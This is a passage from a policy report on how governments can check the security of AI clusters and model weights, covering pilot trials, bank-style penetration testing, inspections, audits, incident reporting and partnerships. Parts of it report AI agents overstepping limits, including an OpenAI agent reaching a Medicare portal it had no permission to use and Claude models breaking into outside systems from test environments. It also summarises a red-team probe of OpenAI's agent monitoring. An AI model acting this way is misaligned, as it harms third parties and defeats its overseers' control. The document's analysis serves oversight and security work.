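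Testers can make up for some of their disadvantage relative to a state attacker by starting with access or information that a state might spend years acquiring. The organisers could give them the design documents, a stolen administrator account or an hour alone with a server. If the weights stay safe anyway, that is much stronger evidence of security than a failed attack from the public internet.

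The number of attacks also limits what a pilot can show. If each attack independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that 20 attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 14%. Testers who see 20 failures and no successes can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 14%. At a 14% success rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 78% chance of getting in. To lower the limit to 1%, the testers would need 299 failures in a row.

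That calculation rests on assumptions that favor the defender. Twenty attacks by one team reflect the same habits and blind spots, so they may provide much less evidence than 20 independent tests. Real attackers also learn from each failure, so their tenth attempt can be much more dangerous than their first. They look for the weakest route, while testers working through a list may spend most of their attempts on well-defended ones. The 14% figure is an upper limit for attacks like those in the trial, and the risk from a determined state could be higher.

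A better trial would let the attackers adapt and report how far each attempt got. Organisers could set goals in advance, for example that testers with a stolen administrator account fail to remove the weights within 30 days, that staff notice them within 24 hours, and that the model loses no more than 5% of its output. The exact numbers are debatable, but choosing them before the trial stops a supplier from declaring success afterwards on whichever measure came out well.

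### Programmes in the UK and the US

Digital Security by Design is the most substantial British precedent. It began in 2019, with £70 million from the government and £117 million promised by industry, to develop CHERI, a technology from the University of Cambridge and the American research institute SRI International. In ordinary software, a programming mistake can let an attacker read or change memory that the program should not touch. A CHERI processor attaches limits to each reference to memory and blocks any attempt to exceed them.

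Arm, the British chip designer, built CHERI into a prototype processor and began distributing it in January 2022 on boards called Morello. Companies and universities could run their own software on CHERI before anyone committed to selling it. Microsoft's security researchers had estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. That estimate was based on known flaws, so it does not show how attackers would respond to the new chips.

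The programme showed that a government can turn an unusual design into working hardware and get it to outside engineers. Commercial adoption has been slower. In June 2026 the UK government was still offering money (the £18 million for hardware security) to help turn research into commercial products. Because Morello was a general-purpose processor, its results apply to the servers that control accelerators, but they do not show that the same protection would work on the accelerators themselves.

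The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) deals more directly with AI but less with compute. The government launched it in 2024 with £8.22 million. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* lists the University of Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and Queen's University Belfast among LASR's partners. Cisco and the government sponsored a scheme for small companies, and those selected were Mind Foundry, Secure Agentics and Tikos Technologies.

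Two of the three work mainly on how models and agents behave. Secure Agentics makes a tool that detects agents acting in unintended ways, and Tikos examines the inner workings of models for weaknesses. But the scheme also covers where AI components come from and whether anyone has altered them, which overlaps with attestation. Plexal's announcement gives no test results, so it is evidence of activity and of who is willing to work with the government, but not yet of better security.

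The government's AI Hardware Plan also funds places where a security pilot could run. One is the Scaling Inference Lab, where companies can try new AI hardware on real workloads. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research for the government, had already committed £50 million to the lab, and the plan adds at least £20 million. The plan presents the lab mainly as a way to demonstrate performance to customers, but it would make sense to test security there too, because the machines, workloads and engineers would already be in place.

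The plan's £750 million supercomputer could serve a similar purpose on a larger scale. It will combine several kinds of chip, and the government will pay for it, so officials could write security trials into the suppliers' contracts before delivery. That is easier than asking a private cloud company to lend them a cluster.

American plans are less advanced. In June 2026, members of the House of Representatives published a discussion draft of a bill that would create a testbed programme run by the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, public and private laboratories would use it to evaluate AI systems together. Those evaluations might test only how models behave. The draft would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes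 for Congress, to review how well security protocols protect model weights. FedScoop reports $100 million a year for CAISI but mentions no separate funding for the testbeds.

### From a small trial to a commercial cluster

Asad and Grunseid measured a single server, while companies train leading models on thousands. Confidential mode blocks the direct route between a server's network card and its accelerators' memory. Data going to another server must instead pass through the processors at both ends, over a slower encrypted path. Nobody can calculate the slowdown for a large cluster from the eight-accelerator result, and Asad and Grunseid do not try to. A newer hardware standard, TDISP, should restore the direct route, but the equipment in the test did not support it.

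Even within one server, the extra time per command rose from about 12 microseconds with one accelerator to about 31 with all eight in the protected group. A pilot that aims to inform rules for training clusters therefore needs at least several servers, connected as they would be in a real data centre, and preferably trials at two or three sizes so that officials can see the trend.

Pilot size also matters because small trials can miss rare faults. Suppose that an attestation fault occurs once in every 1,000 days of one server's operation. It would occur about once every four months in an eight-server trial, which might miss it completely, but about 12 times a day in a cluster of 12,500 servers. At that rate, it could keep an operations team busy around the clock.

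Results also go out of date. The large gap between standard and modified software on the same B200 shows that overhead depends on the software version as much as on the chip. A requirement based on the 2026 H100 figures could exempt operators from a protection that newer chips provide with almost no overhead. Officials would do better to publish the test method and repeat the test on each generation of hardware than to treat one percentage as settled.

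The cost of fitting these protections to an existing site varies widely. Software changes and new attestation rules mostly take engineers' time and some interruption to operations. Diodes, filters and monitoring devices have to be bought, installed and cabled at the edge of the cluster. If the accelerators cannot encrypt their own links or resist tampering, the operator has to buy different ones. A hall without electromagnetic shielding may need rebuilding.

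Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers must talk to chip vendors while the design is still open. Their task force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. That is possible only if the measures that take longest are already in place. A pilot should therefore estimate the cost of each measure separately for a working site and for one still being planned, since a single average would be wrong for both.

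### Who owns the results

The UK does not appear to have said who would own the results of its pilots. Suppliers will reasonably expect to keep their designs and source code. They may also want control over the measurements, which is more of a problem because if each company can veto publication, the public will mainly see the trials that went well, and other buyers may overestimate the technology.

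Newly discovered flaws need different treatment from speed measurements, because publishing them early would help attackers. The supplier should hear about a flaw first and have time to fix it. But the same chip may be running in hundreds of other data centres, whose operators also need a warning. The parties should therefore agree on a disclosure deadline before testing starts, when nobody yet knows whose reputation the findings could damage.

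Governments may not need to spend much on measuring speed. Wang and colleagues at Anonym, part of Mozilla, published a useful study using one rented server, and Asad and Grunseid needed only one larger machine. Outsiders cannot as easily use an accelerator's design documents to attack it, or use what intelligence agencies know about a state hacking group to imitate its methods. Public money would add most to these tests, though officials will also find their results the hardest to publish.

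## Inspections, outside audits and incident reports

A government needs evidence from systems in real use to check whether a company has properly installed a security method on the cluster that holds its most valuable model. A pilot cannot show this. The government can visit a site, have testers attack it with permission, read an auditor's findings or study past failures.

### Site visits by the NSA

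Two bills in the US Congress would have the NSA visit places where companies develop AI, as part of writing guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft. The agency would also review companies' documents on AI security, interview experts and hold roundtables. Two House members from each party introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) in June 2025, and Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced the similar *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* in November.

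Neither bill appears to have advanced since its introduction. Congress enacted a related provision in section 6601 of the annual defence law, the *FY2026 NDAA* (2025), but it leaves out the visits and interviews.

| | House bill | Senate bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced 11 June 2025 | Introduced 19 November 2025 | Law since 18 December 2025 |
| Site visits and interviews | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
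| Where the NSA looks for weaknesses | AI data centres and developers | AI systems, their computing environments and supply chain | Advanced AI technologies and their supply chain |
| Reports to Congress | 90 and 270 days after enactment | 180 and 365 days after enactment | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | Optional, since the NSA may publish at a classified level |

Section 6601 allows the NSA to work with companies "on a voluntary basis". The agency can ask to see a data centre, and a company can invite it. But the section sets no deadline, and Congress will find it harder to tell whether the agency based its guidance on first-hand knowledge or on documents.

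Visits can settle facts that a written reply leaves open. An inspector can ask an engineer to show the list of people with administrator rights, then compare it with the company's policy. Staff often know about shortcuts that the documentation omits. The NSA knows how foreign hackers have broken into other organisations, so it can ask better questions than most officials.

However, the host of an inspection usually knows the date and plans the route. Much of what protects model weights is software, and an inspector can't tell a badly configured server from a well-configured one by looking at it. The bills would require the NSA to make visits without requiring any company to let it in, so the least secure companies could stay out of the sample. The "facility" visited might also be a developer's office, while the weights are stored in a data centre that the developer rents from someone else.

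The House bill goes further than the other two texts by having the NSA identify which levels of security would need substantial government involvement and describe what a project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment would look like. The bill states that this does not authorise any regulation, but Congress would still learn at what point the NSA thinks private companies can no longer protect themselves.

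### How CBEST tests a bank

Penetration testers check defences by attacking them. In threat-led penetration testing, approved testers imitate the particular attackers that a company is likely to face, against its working systems and under a regulator's eye. Britain's financial regulators have done this since 2014 through a scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide for participants, describes four phases:

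1. Initiation takes about six weeks. The regulator writes to the firm and identifies the services whose disruption would do serious harm. The firm lists the computer systems behind them, and the two agree what the testers should try to do, such as copy data or stop a system. The firm then hires accredited providers.
2. Threat intelligence takes about ten weeks. Analysts work out who might plausibly attack the firm and what an outsider could learn about it, then write attack scenarios.
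3. Penetration testing takes about 14 weeks. Testers carry out the scenarios, normally on live systems.
4. Closure takes about four weeks. The firm finalises a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator then supervises the repairs.

The average project lasts 9 to 12 months. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test, and the group can stop it if a system is in danger. To the firm's ordinary security staff, the test looks like a real attack, so the regulator learns whether they notice it and how they respond, which an announced inspection cannot measure.

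The firm chooses and pays the testers, which gives it some influence over them. To limit this influence, CBEST requires each side to report misconduct by the other. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the firm left a vulnerable system out of the test, warned its security staff or pressed for a more favourable report. If testers manipulate the results, the firm must report them to CREST, the industry body that helps accredit them.

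CBEST also handles sensitive details sensibly. The firm removes network addresses, system names and configuration details from the reports before sharing them with the regulator. The regulator can still learn how far the attackers got, but it does not hold technical details that could help an attacker if stolen. Respondents to the UK's 2026 call also left out sensitive details, but no independent tester had checked the information they gave.

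### What the tests found

Until 2023 only the participating firms saw CBEST results, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings*. The regulators now publish an annual summary that names no firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which testers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per assessment.

Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had not patched their systems. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, and helpdesks did little to check who was asking for help. Some networks did not separate software development from live services. Some monitoring systems were poor at detecting data leaving the firm, which would be especially serious for a company trying to protect model weights.

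CBEST had been running for more than a decade by then. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* notes that these gaps persist even in some of the world's most regulated institutions. If banks under this much supervision still make these mistakes, a government should not accept an AI developer's word that it has the basics right.

The firms also rated their own threat intelligence, meaning their ability to collect and use information about attackers, and scored above the target in every category. These ratings may be fair, since understanding attackers is a different skill from stopping them. But a regulator that saw only the ratings would have judged the firms' security much more favorably than one that also saw the test results.

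The published figures do not show how secure the financial sector is as a whole. The summary omits how many tactics failed and at how many firms the testers got what they were after. Regulators also select most participants to suit their supervisory plans, so the 13 are not a random sample.

### What would differ for an AI cluster

CBEST works partly because the regulator that requests a test also supervises the firm afterwards. Developers of leading models have no equivalent supervisor for the security of their weights. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give Ofcom some authority over UK data centres, but it might not cover a developer that rents its compute.

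Getting permission would be harder too. Testers need legal authority for every system they attack, and a developer cannot authorise an attack on machines that belong to its cloud provider. CBEST guidance already covers tests that involve suppliers, and some suppliers join the control group. On a shared cluster, the organisers would also have to keep testers away from other customers' data.

The scope would also need to change. CBEST begins with services whose disruption would hurt the public, but a thief can copy a model without disrupting anything, so an AI scheme would have to begin with the weights. The operator could store a dummy file of the same size under the same protections as the real weights, and testers could try to remove the dummy without anyone noticing.

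A mistake during a test on live systems could stop thousands of accelerators in the middle of a training run. The operator could schedule the test between runs, but then it would not learn whether staff can spot an intruder among the ordinary faults of a busy cluster.

Existing testers could probably cover the office networks and staff accounts through which many attackers would try to reach the weights. Fewer are likely to know accelerator firmware or the links between racks, so an AI scheme would need new tester qualifications. Even good testers would have only months and a fixed budget, and according to the guide, they must respect legal and ethical limits that real attackers ignore. Passing would show that a developer could resist a capable team, which is well short of SL5.

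Publishing the results would be awkward because there are so few leading developers. Thirteen unnamed firms are hard to identify in a sector as large as British finance, but if a summary covered tests on only four AI companies, people would immediately try to guess which one had a particular weakness, such as passwords stored in a spreadsheet. The government might have to delay publication until the companies had fixed the problems, or publish only the most general findings.

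### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks for:

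- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure staff fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Congress or an agency could still turn its measures into law later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

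The companies added dates at a White House meeting on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each will form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. Auditors may therefore start up to a month before the minimum standards are in place, so they could influence those standards but would at first have nothing firm to audit against.

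As reported, the Accord covers how models behave, not the security of compute. It mentions cybersecurity only as one of the dangers that models pose. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes controls that watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent models from hacking other systems. None of these accounts mentions the theft of weights, the firmware on accelerators or the protection of data centres. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out a great deal of AI compute, are not among the signatories.

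The two subjects overlap in one area, network controls. A company has to control the network connections of the machines that run a model to stop it from reaching systems it should not touch. An auditor who checked these controls thoroughly would learn something about the cluster's defences, including whether data could leave it unnoticed. A company could also ask its auditor to examine how well it protects its model weights, though the reported terms do not require it.

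The government might learn little from even a thorough audit, because the auditor reports to the company's own board and the published accounts describe no duty to send the findings to officials. The company hires the auditor, as a bank does under CBEST, but unlike in CBEST, no regulator accredits the auditor, agrees the scope or follows up on the repairs.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

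Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to independent evaluators before they signed, according to Eastland. Both have since published terms. Anthropic gives six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, roughly the same access as an employee, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

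OpenAI spread the work more widely, among METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). All four publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Their access may be similar, but bank examiners work for a public body that can order changes, whereas METR can only report what it finds.

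Redactions can also remove much of a report's value. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how fast the company's AI research was speeding up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's conclusion but could not check much of the reasoning behind it. A report on how a model could be stolen would probably need even heavier redactions. A government that wanted to base rules on such a report would have to see the full version.

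Most of this work concerns models, though one test came closer to security. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how a METR researcher and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. They found some, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Deep access evidently let outsiders find problems that the company had missed or not yet fixed. The same arrangement could be used to test the protection of model weights if the evaluators included people who know how to attack data centres.

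Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, wants outside evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems so they can assess safety measures as well as capabilities, Daily Sabah reports. Each company would decide whether to include the machines and buildings in the scope.

### A warning about theft and a breach in Australia

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, warned in October 2026 that hostile states could steal advanced models that companies had not yet released. UA.News' *Britain to strengthen cyber defences and urge AI companies to improve safety*, relaying a report in the Guardian, says that Irving thought developers' protections could not prevent this. He gave the example of security researchers who tested OpenAI's systems under a programme for ethical hackers and reported that a potentially broad range of information was accessible.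 OpenAI replied that it protects its models with several layers of defence, including encryption and continuous monitoring.

Irving's former job makes his warning worth taking seriously, although AISI mainly tested models. His example is weaker evidence, because "potentially broad" access to information does not mean that the researchers could have copied any weights, and they found the problem because OpenAI had invited people to look. In its reported response, OpenAI listed its defences but did not explain how far the researchers could have gone. The strongest support for Irving's warning is the Financial Times report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

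In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained non-public access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister* (2026) reports that the agent had the harmless task of looking up public spending on medicines but went after data it had no permission to see. The Australian government was not aware of the agent opening any personal medical records and found no sign of a wider compromise, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

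The Australian government did not hear about OpenAI's Medicare breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Such a delay can include the time a company takes to notice a problem and the time it takes to tell the victim, and a legal reporting deadline usually shortens only the time it takes to tell the victim.

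Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments. These were mainly failures of the models' behaviour, but they also bear on compute security because an operator can limit which outside systems its machines may contact. Properly isolated test machines would have prevented the intrusions however the models behaved. After the summer's incidents, the NCSC warned that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

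### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but did not. For instance, an intruder might reach the server that holds a model's weights and fail to steal them only because a limit on outgoing data slowed the transfer. Near misses are valuable evidence because they are more common than disasters and can show which defence prevented the harm.

The UK said on 12 October that it might have companies report near misses. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could help identify and report them, and how people could learn from AI incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) added that the government would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to comply.

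Nuala Polo, UK policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned that a reporting duty might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services.

That last objection is the most important, because a hospital attacked by an AI agent may see some odd traffic and never learn where it came from, while the developer has the agent's logs. The Lords' later amendment on incidents involving AI agents may answer part of the criticism. But ministers were mainly thinking about AI-driven attacks and loss of control over AI systems, so a failed attempt to steal weights from a developer's cluster might not be covered.

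Any reporting scheme would also need a clear threshold for what counts as an incident. A large company blocks malicious emails every day, and officials would be overwhelmed if it had to report each one. A company allowed to decide for itself what was serious, however, might report almost nothing. For compute, a workable rule might cover any unauthorised person or program that reaches a system holding model weights, whether or not any data leaves it. Companies would be more willing to comply if the government promised not to punish them for an honest report.

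Early warnings from staff would also be worth collecting. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A count of incidents would not include those warnings, which may have been the most useful evidence available at the time.

### Why disclosed incidents mislead

An intrusion becomes public only if someone notices it, understands what it was and discloses it. If each of those steps happened half the time, the public would hear about one intrusion in eight. The real proportions are unknown and surely vary between companies, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

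Suppose one company suffers ten intrusions, notices eight and discloses them all. Another suffers 40, notices four and discloses those. The second company looks twice as safe, although intruders got in four times as often. A government that ranked companies by disclosed incidents, or punished them for each disclosure, would reward poor monitoring.

Some kinds of incident are also much easier to notice than others. Criminals who lock a company's files reveal the attack when they demand a ransom, but a spy who copies a model leaves the original in place and has good reason to stay hidden. When an AI agent breaks into someone else's system, both the developer and the victim may have records of it, so either could discover it.

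Companies' incentives add to the imbalance in the public record for 2026, which contains plenty about agents that escaped and very little about people who broke in. A developer can present publishing its models' misbehaviour as openness about safety, but an account of how an intruder reached its weights would only worry customers. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

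The dates of reported incidents can also mislead. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases dated from May or June. The agents may have behaved unusually badly in those months, or OpenAI may have searched its records for that period more carefully.

Disclosed incidents are good evidence that a particular failure can happen, and a detailed account can show which defence failed, but they don't reliably show how often such failures happen. Threat-led tests could help estimate this, because the organisers know how many attacks took place. If testers carried out 20 intrusions across several companies and security staff noticed five, ten reported intrusions would suggest about 40 real ones. This assumes that companies report everything they notice and that real intruders are as easy to spot as testers. State hackers are probably harder to spot, so the true number could be higher.

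## Partnership agreements between governments and companies

In a partnership, officials deal with the same company for years, so they can ask follow-up questions and notice changes, whereas an inspection or an incident report describes a cluster at one moment. Companies take part by choice, so what a government learns depends heavily on the terms of the agreement.

Governments have tried or proposed four kinds of partnership. Testing agreements let officials examine developers' models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a separate American scheme with a leading role for the NSA. Agencies and companies can also tell each other about attacks, or split the cost of research into protection that a company would not pay for alone.

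| | Who pays | Who sees what | Who may publish | What the company gains | How either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | US government, $10 million a year | Officials test models before and after release | CAISI did until the administration stopped it in June 2026 | Expert tests for national security risks | Voluntary, with no exit terms in NIST's announcement |
| AISI testing | UK government, about £66 million a year | AISI tests models, usually before release | AISI, and developers in their own model reports | Flaws found before release | A developer can withhold any model |
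| Executive Order 14409 | US agencies, from existing budgets | Agencies get up to 30 days with a model | Benchmarks are classified and access comes with nondisclosure terms | A say in who else gets early access | A developer can decline, and a president can revoke the order |
| Threat sharing | Each side covers its own costs | Anyone can read a public advisory, but classified details require clearance | Whoever holds the information | Warnings about particular attackers | Either side can stop sharing |
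| Jointly funded research | Government and companies | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Money, secure sites and classified help | When the contract or the funding ends |

### Testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American agreements in 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two. All five major US developers were then taking part, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

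NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments. Microsoft said that CAISI's technical and national security expertise complements its own testing (News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*).

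AISI has similar voluntary agreements in the UK and seems to get more public results from them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have shared its findings privately, but outsiders cannot check this.

Governments learn very little about data centres from these agreements. NIST's announcement doesn't mention any examination of servers, firmware, administrator accounts or buildings. The tests can indirectly help officials judge how much protection a model's weights need, because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards, and testing the model without them shows roughly what the thief would gain. The tests don't show how well the weights are protected.

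A test can even add to the risk. If a developer sends its weights to a government facility, officials have another copy to guard.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. The NSA's director uses classified benchmarks to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

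The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework but did not disclose the document, the test measures or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many leading models the scheme covers. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the government defined covered models too narrowly.

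Under this scheme the NSA, like CAISI, examines the model and not the machines that hold it. The order also sets no security requirements for a covered model's weights, so a developer could leave their defences unchanged even if the NSA concluded that the model was dangerously good at hacking banks. Thirty days would be too short to test those defences seriously, since a CBEST project takes 9 to 12 months.

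The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. AI tools now find flaws faster than people can sort them. According to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, the clearinghouse is meant to stop organisations from duplicating each other's work and to help government and industry engineers decide what to fix first. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes a more modest tool that receives reports, checks them and removes duplicates before they enter CISA's existing system. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in help with setting priorities.

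Some of those flaws will be in software that AI clusters use, so Gold Eagle could make clusters safer. But officials would learn only that a flaw exists, not which operators have it or whether they have installed the patch. The clearinghouse mainly coordinates repairs and does not order them. A collection of unfixed flaws is also an attractive target for attackers. At the launch, the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

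### Threat sharing and the distillation advisory

The NSA, FBI and CISA published their advisory warning of distillation on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk reported that, according to the agencies, six China-based companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions with US models since at least late 2024. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the advisory the US government's most detailed public account of distillation.

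Here the state is giving information to companies, although the developers must have known part of it already, because the queries went through their own systems. But each developer normally sees only the queries to its own models and would struggle to find out what officials in Beijing know. Agencies can compare attacks on several companies and add intelligence about who is behind them. A public advisory also reaches small developers that have no contacts at the NSA. But the six companies can read it too, so the agencies would have to share their most useful clues privately.

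Large developers had a commercial interest in the advisory because it named their competitors. By July the administration was already considering sanctions on Chinese companies over distillation, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The developers' interest doesn't make the advisory wrong, but it makes distillation an easy subject to cooperate on, whereas a company has much less to gain from telling the NSA that an intruder reached its own weights.

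Gekker and colleagues want a permanent organisation through which governments and companies can share information with each other, modelled on the information sharing and analysis centres that banks, energy companies and hospitals use. AI companies already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but not all of them belong to it and it covers security only in limited depth. Companies also worry that sharing information with competitors could break antitrust law, or that an honest report could expose them to a lawsuit. Gekker and colleagues suggest legal protection for reports made in good faith, and note that the organisation's database would need strong security.

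### Jointly funded research and the route to SL5

The same paper contains the most specific public estimates of how long better security would take. Gekker and colleagues think AI developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. They estimate that SL5, the level meant to stop attacks by the most capable states, would take at least five years and require active help from national security agencies.

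One argument for these partnerships is that SL5 requires isolated facilities at secure locations and counterintelligence work to catch foreign agents, and a company lacks the powers to run its own counterintelligence service. Another is that a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security, because each additional layer of protection costs more than the last while much of the benefit goes to the public.

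Proposed partnerships include shared secure sites, joint research, direct subsidies and tests in which government experts attack a company's defences. The US Energy Department's laboratories are a natural place to start because they already guard nuclear materials and secrets. Governments could also promise to buy from companies that reach a verified security level, which, unlike a research grant, would tie payment to results.

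The estimates deserve some caution because, although the expert panel chose and ranked the paper's priorities, individual authors wrote the detailed sections from their own knowledge, and this section does not explain the five-year figure. The Financial Times report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 is consistent with the first estimate but hardly tests it. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is more ambitious, since five years from the paper's publication would be mid-2031. The target is a goal, so it can differ from the estimate without either being wrong, but a government would plan its spending quite differently around each.

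The panel ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance but not among the ten most cost-effective measures. The cost-effectiveness score accounted for how hard each measure would be to carry out. Partnerships are also among the recommendations from which Irregular could profit.

Governments have funded security research jointly with companies, as the UK did with the CHERI processor. The UK's programme on secure AI infrastructure could lead to similar joint funding, but so far only government bodies run it.

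The closest American equivalent is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days after the executive order. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence until early October to develop partnerships with willing companies. These may include threat intelligence, staff vetting, joint attack exercises, research that companies "cannot undertake alone" and better physical and cyber security for data centres. Officials doing this work would see real clusters, which neither CAISI's agreements nor the executive order provides for. But the memorandum does not require the agencies to name the companies or publish what they learn. The work also depends on current or future funding from Congress.

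### Arguments for partnership

Through partnerships, intelligence agencies can share what they know about state hackers with companies. A company needs cleared staff and suitable premises before it can receive classified intelligence. Gekker and colleagues propose adapting government clearances for people who handle model weights. Ordinary employment checks cover criminal records and past jobs, but usually miss debts or foreign contacts that a spy could exploit. In one case of insider theft, a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

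Underinvestment in security by companies is a good reason for the state to act, but it could require companies to fund the protection themselves instead of paying for it. Partnership makes most sense where the state has something companies can't buy, such as an intelligence agency's attack methods, or where nobody yet knows whether a measure will work.

The effect of these agreements on trust is harder to measure. Companies give CAISI models without safeguards, which they would not give to most outsiders, so working together evidently makes them more open. There is little public evidence that this openness extends to their data centres. It could do so if the same officials kept returning and never leaked what they saw. A company might then tell them about a weakness that it would leave out of a written reply.

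### Arguments against partnership

The simplest objection to a voluntary scheme is that it depends on goodwill, because even a company that joins can decide what to show. When Senator Mark Warner said in June that a purely voluntary approach would put banks and national security at risk, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the executive order struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety" (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026)). Both were mainly discussing how to defend banks and other infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks. Warner's point applies even more strongly to the security of AI clusters, because companies with something to hide have the least reason to volunteer.

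Partnership can also lead to capture, in which officials start to serve the industry they are supposed to check. Testers who need a company's permission to see its future models have a reason not to embarrass it, and they may also hope to work there. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector and suggested bringing them into government for "tours of duty" (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). That would improve the government's expertise, but people on short tours would know that they might next work for a company they had tested.

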